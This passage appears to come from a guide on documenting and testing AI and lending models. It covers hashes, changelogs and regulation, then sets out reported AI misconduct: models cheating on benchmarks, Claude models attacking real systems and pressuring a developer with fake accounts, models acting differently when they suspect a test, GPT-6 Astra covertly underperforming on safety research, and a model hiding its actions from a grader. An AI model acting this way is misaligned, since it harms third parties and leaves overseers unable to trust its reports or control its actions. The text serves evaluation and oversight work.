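Before anyone drafts a card, an engineer has to establish which model it will describe. A cryptographic hash identifies the model more reliably than a version number, which two different files can share by mistake. The hash is a short string computed from the model's file, and changing even one parameter produces a completely different string. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one on the card.

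A lender needs one identifier for its whole lending system, because a hash of the model file does not change when the lender changes other parts. Those parts include the cut-off score, the code that prepares the inputs, the table of reason codes and the baseline sample for SHAP values, and they all affect what an applicant receives. For a language model, the identifier also has to cover the filters, the settings and the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model).

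Amironesei and Dunietz advise developers to start drafting while the model is still in development, because staff who start after the launch date is fixed end up reconstructing the early stages from memory. They recommend that each specialist record their own part of the work and that a coordinator, whom they call a "documentarian", combine the parts. They warn against giving one person the whole job, since nobody knows every stage well enough.

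Someone other than the drafter should then check each figure, along with its model version, test set and settings, against the test logs. A developer may test many versions of a model, so figures from an earlier one can easily slip in. For the system card on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several snapshots from different points in training, some without safety training. Most results in the card describe the final model, but many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest. Using the highest score is a cautious way to choose safeguards, but a reader who takes it as the released model's score may overestimate what that model can do.

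Lawyers check the documents for trade secrets, personal data and promises the company may not be able to keep. Risk staff ask whether the evidence supports the intended use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls good criticism of this kind "effective challenge", which requires reviewers with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get things changed. A reviewer who reports to the manager launching the model may have the expertise but lack the independence and standing.

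For Anthropic's sign-off on Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, which a separate internal team criticised. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decided which level of safeguards the model needed. These roles were separate, but everyone involved works for the company. The executives' decision concerned the safeguards, so it does not confirm that every number in the card is correct.

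Each approval should cover one model version with its own identifier, such as a hash. If engineers fix a bug after sign-off, the approved card describes a model the company never released. A lender can prevent this by having its release software block any model whose hash has no approved card. The published card should carry the same identifier and a date, and the model's download or product page should link to it.

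The model's owner should also list in advance the events that require a revision, such as retraining, a new input, a different cut-off, a new use or an error in a published figure. Otherwise, busy staff will have to decide each time whether a change is "material", and they will be tempted to say it isn't to avoid the paperwork. When a document is revised, the lender should archive the old version with the dates when it applied, together with the old model and logs.

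### One retraining, nine documents

Suppose a vendor retrains the scoring model that a Colorado lender uses. Version 3 counted recent credit enquiries. Version 4 instead uses rent payment data that the lender buys from a reporting agency.

| Document | What changes | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Update notice to the lender | New version, new input | Vendor |
| Model inventory | Identifier and start date for version 4, end date for version 3 | Model's owner at the lender |
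| Validation report | New tests, normally before first use | Validation team |
| Model card | Inputs, training dates, results by group, limitations | Vendor, with the lender's own test results |
| Feature importance summary | All scores, and probably the baseline sample | Data scientists |
| Reason-code table | Drops the phrase for enquiries, adds one for rent payments | Compliance staff |
| Refusal letter | The agency that supplied the rent data, the version number | Compliance staff |
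| Web page behind the public notice | Types and sources of data | Legal staff |
| Reviewer's form | How to check a disputed rent record | Lending managers |

The short notice beside the "apply" button can stay as it is. Almost everything else changes, including explanations unrelated to rent, because retraining can change how the remaining inputs rank. The lender therefore has to retest its method of selecting reasons, even for reasons whose wording stays the same.

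The changeover can also produce wrong letters. The lender might use version 3 to refuse someone on Monday, mainly because of recent enquiries, then switch to version 4 on Tuesday and write the letter a week later. If the letter software uses version 4's reason-code table, which has no phrase for enquiries, the letter may leave out the principal reason. To avoid this, the software should record the version with each decision and use that version's table. Staff can also use this record to answer an applicant who asks months later why the lender refused them.

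### A system card with four revisions

Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 card in February 2026 and had revised it four times by March 6. A changelog on the second page lists each revision. Some entries correct trivial errors, such as changing a visual test score from 70.7% to 70.6%.

One revision, on February 10, narrowed a promise in the new card. Anthropic had committed to write a report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model secretly undermines people's work) for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. The new card had repeated this commitment as covering "all future models", and Anthropic added the word "frontier" to match the original. A week later it released Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it does not class as a frontier model. That model's card contains a short analysis of sabotage risk instead of a full report, on the grounds that the model was no more capable than Opus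 4.6 in any relevant respect. The correction looks honest, and outsiders can judge this for themselves because the changelog records the change.

The last two revisions lowered scores because Anthropic had improved its software for detecting cheating. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, the software found three more answers that Opus 4.6 had reached by unintended means, and the model's best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. The software found nine such answers for Sonnet 4.6, whose score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. The changes are small, but each entry gives the old score, the new score and the reason. Anthropic also said it had rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so some results for other setups may still be slightly too high.

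Anthropic publishes each revision as a separate file at its own address and leaves the old files online. The Sonnet 4.6 card, which Anthropic also revised on March 6, still links to a copy of the Opus 4.6 card whose changelog stops at February 10. Readers who follow the link see scores that Anthropic has since corrected. A link to the newest version at the top of each old copy would fix this, but someone would have to add it with every revision.

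A correction can matter even if no score changes. In June, Anthropic corrected the card for Claude Opus 4.8, which had stated a limit of one million tokens when the budget was unlimited. Readers would have misjudged any comparison between Opus 4.8 and a model that had worked under a real limit.

### How a card and its model come apart

A product name often stays the same when the model behind it changes. Developers may offer a language model under a fixed name, which always refers to the same parameters, and under a name such as "latest", which refers to the newest version. A lender that tests one version and then uses the "latest" name can end up running a model it never tested. Names such as "ChatGPT" are even less specific, because they cover a whole product, including its tools, prompts and settings.

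Those settings can change behaviour while the model stays the same. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium to cut waiting times, and reconsidered after users complained about the quality. The model's hash would have stayed the same, so a deployer needs to log the settings alongside the model version to detect such a change.

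Safeguards can change just as quickly. In June, Willison (2026) drew attention to Anthropic's policy of silently interfering with some requests about AI development. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It withdrew the policy after researchers protested, so any description of it was immediately outdated. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objects to a background measure that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. Customers who run their own tests could easily mistake such a measure for a limit of the model.

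Developers often adapt an open model by training it further, merging it with another or compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer report in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) that the cards for the resulting copies often extend the original's card. The original's account of its training data is still useful, but its test results may no longer apply. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that further training can weaken a language model's safety behaviour even when the new data is harmless. A copy's card should therefore state which results its developer measured on the copy and which came from the original.

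Companies also edit published figures without a changelog. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the September 3 launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The model's listed hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first copies, 2% by early evening and 4.2% again by the next day. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered reversing the change because the higher score reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

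OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, tools and test run, and that it had made corrections so that users could compare models meaningfully. Vincent Sunn Chen, an engineer at another company, agreed that scores often change in the last hours before a launch. Some of the edits favoured Anthropic's models, which suggests OpenAI wasn't only trying to flatter its own. But readers couldn't tell which hallucination rate was right. Two Stanford researchers pointed out that Astra's system card doesn't state how many items the hallucination test contained. Chen would like companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Anthropic's changelogs nearly do this, and a launch post could include a changelog as easily as a system card could.

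### What the rules require

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued new guidance for US banks on managing model risk, the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. It replaced SR 11-7, the letter that had guided banks since 2011. The new guidance describes validation before first use as the general practice. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and add controls, such as restricting its use. Banks should also monitor models once they are in use, keep an inventory of them, and validate vendors' models even if the vendor withholds the code.

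The letter SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, and for documentation that someone unfamiliar with the model could follow. The 2026 guidance that replaced it sets no fixed review interval and has only a short paragraph on documentation. Regulators expect the new guidance to be relevant mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on unsafe practices and violations of law.

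The guidance also covers only part of a modern lending system. The regulators excluded generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing, so it doesn't cover a language model that writes refusal letters. It also excludes fixed rules with no statistical basis, which would include a knockout rule like the one on green cards at Earnest. A bank that listed only what the guidance defines as models could therefore miss both the language model and the rule, either of which could lead to wrong reasons in a refusal letter. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones.

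Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that anything presented as current in a public document match the latest version of the model. A developer should decide how to store and label older versions, which may still be useful. A card that includes information from after the release, such as monitoring results, should give the date of its last update. Dividing a card into parts that can be replaced separately makes it easier to update.

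Colorado makes some of this compulsory from January 1, 2027. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), developers must give deployers technical documentation and notify them of material updates, and both must keep compliance records for at least three years. Regulation B already requires lenders to keep applications and related records for 25 months, so a Colorado lender must keep its records on covered software for the longer period. The update notice is the more valuable duty because a lender needs to know about a change before it can revise its reason codes.

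The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has the longest retention period. Developers who sign it undertake to keep earlier versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. They also undertake to update the documentation when the relevant information changes, including for new versions of the same model. For models that pose the most serious risks, they also send safety reports to the Commission's AI Office. They must normally update the report on their most capable model at least every six months, with an exception if the model's capabilities and uses have not changed.

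California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report, which can be part of a system card, includes the release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, as ZwillGen explains. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. The act does not define "substantially modified", so each developer initially decides whether further training requires a new report. A developer that makes many small updates might never consider any of them substantial, even if the total change is large.

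### The Midas Project's allegation

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, keep it current and follow it. Each company chooses its own rules, but breaking them can cost up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI published the framework it uses for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. It covers cyber offence, chemical and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in all four categories and assigning it a risk tier from one to three in each.

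In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. The cards apply an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI gave Astra its highest rating for cyber risk, "critical". But according to the Midas Project, that policy does not assess loss of control. The omission stands out because OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face.

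OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It said that the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explains how its practices fit the law. It had said much the same when it published the newer document.

This answer does not explain where the tiers are. OpenAI may have assigned them internally without publishing them. In that case, the dispute would be about whether the system cards include enough of the results, since SB 53 reports must summarise the findings of risk assessments, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it would be much harder to argue that the company had followed its framework. Either way, an approver with a checklist of the framework's commitments would have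 noticed the gap before each release.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state in August to toughen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. California sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, so the case may not settle whether the missing tiers violated SB 53.

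### Bills of materials and signatures

Software can check some of the links between a document and a model. Companies use a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a product's components, to find every product that contains a faulty part. Two common formats for these lists now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added support for machine-learning models and model-card information in 2023. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added sections for AI models and datasets in 2024.

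An entry in a bill of materials can list a model's hash, the model it came from, its training datasets and its licence. If a dataset turns out to contain serious errors, a bank can search its bills of materials for every model trained on it. Each night, the bank can also compare the listed hashes with those of the models it is running and get an alert when they differ. The search works only if suppliers fill in the entries, so it will miss a fine-tuned copy whose developer left out the original model. A hash comparison cannot show that a model card's description of intended use is out of date.

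A developer can digitally sign a document with a secret key, and readers can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the developer's key signed the file (origin) and that nobody has altered it since (integrity). If the developer signs the hashes of the card and the model together, the signature also proves which card the developer attached to which model. This would stop someone from passing off a modified model under the original's card.

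A signature does not prove that a document is true or current. A developer can sign a card with an invented accuracy figure, and a lender can sign a refusal letter with the wrong reasons. The superseded copy of the Opus 4.6 card would pass a signature check for as long as the key remained valid, so readers would also need a signed list of current versions.

Special hardware can provide stronger evidence that a reported score belongs to a particular model. Some processors have a protected area that runs a program and issues a signed statement of which program ran and on which data, a process called attestation. Vasisht Duddu and colleagues applied it to model documentation in *Laminator* (2024). The protected hardware runs the accuracy test and signs the result along with the identities of the model and the test data, so the developer cannot substitute a better score. The paper also proposes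 "inference cards", which tie one output to the model and input that produced it. A lender could use one to prove that version 3 of its model scored a particular applicant.

Even with attestation, the developer still chooses the test, so a genuine score can come from unrepresentative test cases. An inference card proves where a credit score came from but doesn't give the reason for it. The reader also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program that ran the test.

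### Cards drafted by language models

Keeping cards current takes time, so researchers have tried giving the work to language models. Toma and colleagues tested two tasks on 48 cards from Hugging Face's most popular models, each with at least 1,000 words of description. The first task was to rearrange an existing card under standard headings. The typical card contained 69 pieces of information, and the median loss was 4.5%, or about three pieces. Only 1.9% of sections contained misplaced text.

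In the second, harder task, the language model had to write a new card from the project's files and any associated research paper. Of the 48 cards, 26 were entirely correct, and most of the others had a single inaccurate section. Typical errors were speculation and citations that didn't support the text. The research paper was by far the most useful source. The generated cards differed most from the human ones in sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations, where a buyer looks for reasons not to use a model. Toma and colleagues chose well-documented models, so results are likely to be worse for the neglected models that most need a card.

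*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested card-writing on a larger scale, with 2,541 models and datasets. It found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the sources, so a developer cannot judge a drafting tool by how many fields it fills in. The cards improved when a second language model checked several drafts against the sources and merged them. Two human annotators gave these edited cards an average of about 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for unedited ones. Agreement between drafts was a poor sign of quality, however. Three language models agreed closely about ethical considerations, mainly because the sources contained so little about them.

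A tool designed to fill every gap in a card can do more harm than one that leaves some fields empty. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that fills empty fields using the cards of similar models. In the paper's own evaluation, the system did better than human authors on cards for datasets and came close to them on cards for models. But another developer's method of filtering training data is no evidence of what this developer did. The borrowed text would be plausible but possibly false, and a careful buyer who would have asked about an empty field might not question it.

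Ordinary code can copy test scores and version numbers from the logs into the card without rewording them, so this step doesn't need a language model. A language model can then draft the descriptive sections, instructed to cite a source for each statement and to leave a field empty if it finds none. The engineers who know where the documented model fails should write the limitations, and a named person should check the finished card against that model's hash before approving it.

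## Testing whether a model behaves as its documents say

A card can carry the right hash and still be wrong about how the model behaves. To check the card, a tester has to run the model, and the card has to make a claim that a test result could contradict. Chae and colleagues criticise warnings such as "May generate harmful content", which is consistent with any result. A card could instead say "Refuses at least 99% of the requests in test set A, with the default system prompt", which would be false if the model complied with 30 requests in 1,000. Chae and colleagues also want cards to state when safeguards weaken, for instance when a user disguises a request as role-play or builds up to it over several messages, and each of those conditions would give testers another prediction to check.

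### Rerunning a published figure

Virginia's guidebook describes a fictional food-benefits model with a stated accuracy of 91.5%. To reproduce that figure, a tester needs the same version and settings, which for a language model include the token budget, number of attempts and grading method. A rerun on the original test cases should give a result very close to 91.5%. If it doesn't, the tester should check for a difference in version or settings before concluding that the figure was misreported.

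A match shows only that the developer reported the test correctly. A harder test uses new cases of the same kind, such as 1,000 applications from the same years that the developer never saw. The result will then vary by chance even if the card is right. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.915 \times 0.085}{1000}} \approx 0.009$$

so about 95% of such tests would give a figure between 89.8% and 93.2%. A result of 90.5% is no reason to doubt the card, but 87% is.

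The last step is to test the model on cases closer to real use. In the guidebook's example, accuracy falls to 72% for applications with missing income documents. Suppose it is 93% for complete applications and that 7% of the test cases were incomplete, which gives the stated average of about 91.5%. In an office where 30% of applications arrive incomplete, accuracy would be about 87%. The office would have nearly five more errors per hundred applications than it expected, even though the card was correct.

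In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare models. They followed the original procedure, but accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. The models that did best on the old photographs mostly did best on the new ones too, so the published scores remained a good guide to which model to choose, but they overstated how often it would be right on new data.

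### What a test with no failures shows

Safety claims often concern rare events, where the arithmetic is less forgiving. Suppose a system card reports that a model leaked no confidential data in 1,000 trials. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the $n$ trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The usual convention is to find the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

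$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model doesn't fail in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A clean run of 1,000 trials is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, which would mean about 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To support a claim of less than one failure in a million, a developer would need about three million clean trials.

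Even this holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a developer makes 1,000 prompts by rewording 50 templates, the results may contain little more information than 50 trials would, for which the rule gives a limit of 6%. Adding more trials doesn't help if they all leave out the situations in which the model fails.

### Gaps and confirmations

A model's published performance figures don't always hold up when other engineers reuse it. Wenxin Jiang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners who used models from Hugging Face, and they described differences between claimed and actual performance as one of their main problems. The interviews don't measure how common such differences are. Diego Montes and colleagues (2022) compared 36 models across four public collections. Copies of the same well-known network should behave alike, but among the ten largest discrepancies,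 accuracy differed by 1.23 to 2.62 percentage points and running time by 9% to 131%. An engineer could have relied on the accuracy figures for most purposes, but anyone with a time limit had to measure speed directly.

A much larger gap appeared in April 2025, when Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported that Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. That score put Maverick in second place. It was accurate, but it belonged to what the announcement called an "experimental chat version", and the public could download only the standard one. LMArena's operators complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to please human voters. When they added the released model to the ranking, it came in around 32nd.

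Some outside tests support the developer's account. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was well below its human researchers at AI research, and reported that METR's tests supported this. METR (2026) later evaluated Mythos 5.2 and found it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. This is weaker confirmation than a rerun of Anthropic's tests would be, because METR relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. Its observations also date from September 23 and concern an early snapshot of a model that customers got in November.

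### Scores that include cheating

Rerunning a test can reproduce a model's score exactly without showing how the model got it. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security firm Dreadnode gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average. But 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online or reading the file that held the answer, so the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold.

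Kouremetis contrasts this with the card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reported scores near 100% on a similar benchmark, Cybench, without an audit for cheating. This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 cheated, but readers can't rule it out. In an earlier review of Cybench logs, NIST found only four solutions taken from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Newer models may cheat more, and Dreadnode also counted methods other than looking up answers.

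Cheating rates also depend heavily on the prompt. When Dreadnode forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but some prompts made four of the models cheat more. A deployer that writes its own prompts therefore can't assume a published rate applies to its system.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found cheating in all five models it examined. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the models took banned shortcuts in 7.8% to 14.1% of their runs (475 per model) and, when AISI asked about the shortcuts afterwards, described them as wrong less than half the time.

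In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results from its own tests of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

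The developers' own figures come from different tests. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported Anthropic's results from a deliberately weakened test environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside that environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

| Tester | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, as reported by Constantin | Runs with a banned shortcut, in cyber tests | 7.8% to 14.1% |
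| Kouremetis | Passes that involved cheating, in cyber tests | 37.1% across 22 models |
| Gray Swan | Runs with cheating, on ordinary tasks | 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon |
| Anthropic | Scenarios where the model used outside files or credentials | 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, 39% for Mythos 5 |

The similarity between Gray Swan's 4.1% and Anthropic's 3.1% is at best weak support for Anthropic's account, even though Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share a model. A model could delete a colleague's file without ever leaving its test environment, in which case the two figures would be unrelated.

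Small differences within Gray Swan's ranking also deserve caution. A model would average 0.8% over 25 scenarios if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A few more scenarios like that one could easily change the order at the top, but they could hardly close the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the scores harder to inflate but prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests.

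### What Anthropic's cards said before the incidents

In September and October 2026, Anthropic published three accounts of its models acting on real systems without permission. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

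On October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, the company reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. *Fortune* described a July case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

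The third account concerns a test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

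The company's earlier documents had not promised that this would never happen. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, called the final version "greatly improved" but said that reckless and deceptive behaviours "do not appear to be completely absent", as quoted in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. The card thus warned readers about this kind of failure but gave no figure for how often to expect it.

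The statement about Mythos 5 has held up less well. Anthropic's card for that model described its behaviour in tests as "roughly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 4.8. XenoSpectrum reports that when Anthropic and AISI later investigated the incident, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. The card and the investigations can both be right, because the card summarised a broad set of tests and the investigations concentrated on one kind of situation, with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The card would still have given the wrong impression to a company that wanted to use Mythos 5 for security work, because the company needed to know how the model behaved in that situation.

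The rate of such behaviour depends heavily on the situation. After finding the first incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity, and found four cases of that severity. Most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity for such behaviour, so dividing four by 481 million would understate how often it happens when the model has the opportunity. AISI found unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 11% to 35% for that model and task.

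A developer may also miss a failure in its own records. One of the four cases dates from January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, whose card came out in February. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed this case because it excluded a set of tests that also had internet access. The company found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. In the wider search, software flagged 9.2 million transcripts and Claude reviewed them, so the conclusion that no other severe cases occurred depends partly on how well Claude judges Claude's conduct.

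In simulations, AISI reproduced the behaviour from its own security incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. An evaluator who tested the model's ethics by asking it questions would have wrongly predicted that it wouldn't attack. Other developers' models gave similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

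### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes good results harder to interpret. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AISI tested the alignment of a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of runs the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated, or that it behaved differently as a result.

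A model might behave better when it suspects a test, which would make test results misleading. Suppose it misbehaves in 0.5% of cases when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but in only 10% of real use, the measured rate will be about 0.7% and the rate in real use about 4.6%, nearly seven times as high. More trials would only measure the 0.7% more precisely. To estimate the rate in real use, an evaluator would need to know how often the model suspects a test there and how much the suspicion changes its behavior.

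The system card for Mythos 5.2 provides part of this information. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review each transcript from its automated behaviour tests. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% is lower than AISI's 96% partly because Anthropic counted only cases where treating the situation as a test affected a choice, whereas AISI counted any consideration that it might be a test.

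Cheema objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much better or worse evaluation awareness made the model behave. The complaint is fair, because a reader who knows that awareness shaped choices in 43% of the transcripts has good reason to trust the results less but can't tell which way to adjust them. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

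A model may also behave worse when it believes it is in a test or simulation. Mythos 5 seems to have attacked real people partly because it believed they were simulated, and a model that is reckless only in what it believes is a game would behave worse in tests than in use. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The incident they report supports this recommendation, since the targets were real and the model had bad reasons for believing otherwise.

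Claims that a model has improved are also harder to assess when the model may be able to tell it is being tested. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when investigators put them in similar situations, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or greater awareness of being tested. Customers should see the improvement too if it came from training, but they may not if it came from awareness of the test.

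### Doing worse work without saying so

Tests of ability have a related weakness, because a model may score lower than it could have. On November 4, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the tasks were framed as capabilities research and about 10% when they were framed as safety research. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap.

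Like the altered loan applications that researchers use to find hidden influences on a decision, this design provides a comparison. Someone who looked only at the safety tasks would not have known that 10% was low. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, which was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. The company thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

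A system card that reported only one of the two framings would have misled readers about the other. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. An evaluator therefore can't assume the next version will behave like either Astra or Sol.

### Evidence from inside the model

When a model's outward behaviour may be unreliable evidence, evaluators can look at its written reasoning and internal activity. The written reasoning is becoming less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

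A model's internal activity can contain things it never writes down. In one training episode described by IST, Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the software grading it. It recorded none of this in the scratchpad where it was supposed to reason, so a reviewer who had only the scratchpad would have seen nothing wrong.

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside models. In its *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools on its working systems, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

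The 43% figure seems to deserve the same weight. It rests on an investigator's reading of internal signals and a judge's opinion of that reading, and either could be wrong. Researchers can check such a reading by suppressing the signal that seems to represent "this is a test" and running the same scenario again. If the model then behaves worse, the original result overstated how well it behaves, and the size of the change provides the kind of estimate that Cheema found missing. Researchers would also have to suppress unrelated signals of similar strength for comparison, because damaging any part of a model may change how it behaves.

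### Who can check

Only someone with access to a model's parameters can run an experiment like that. A customer can rerun many published tests through the ordinary product, but the product's safeguards are on, and the developer may have withdrawn the version the card describes. Outside evaluators get more access, on terms that vary widely.

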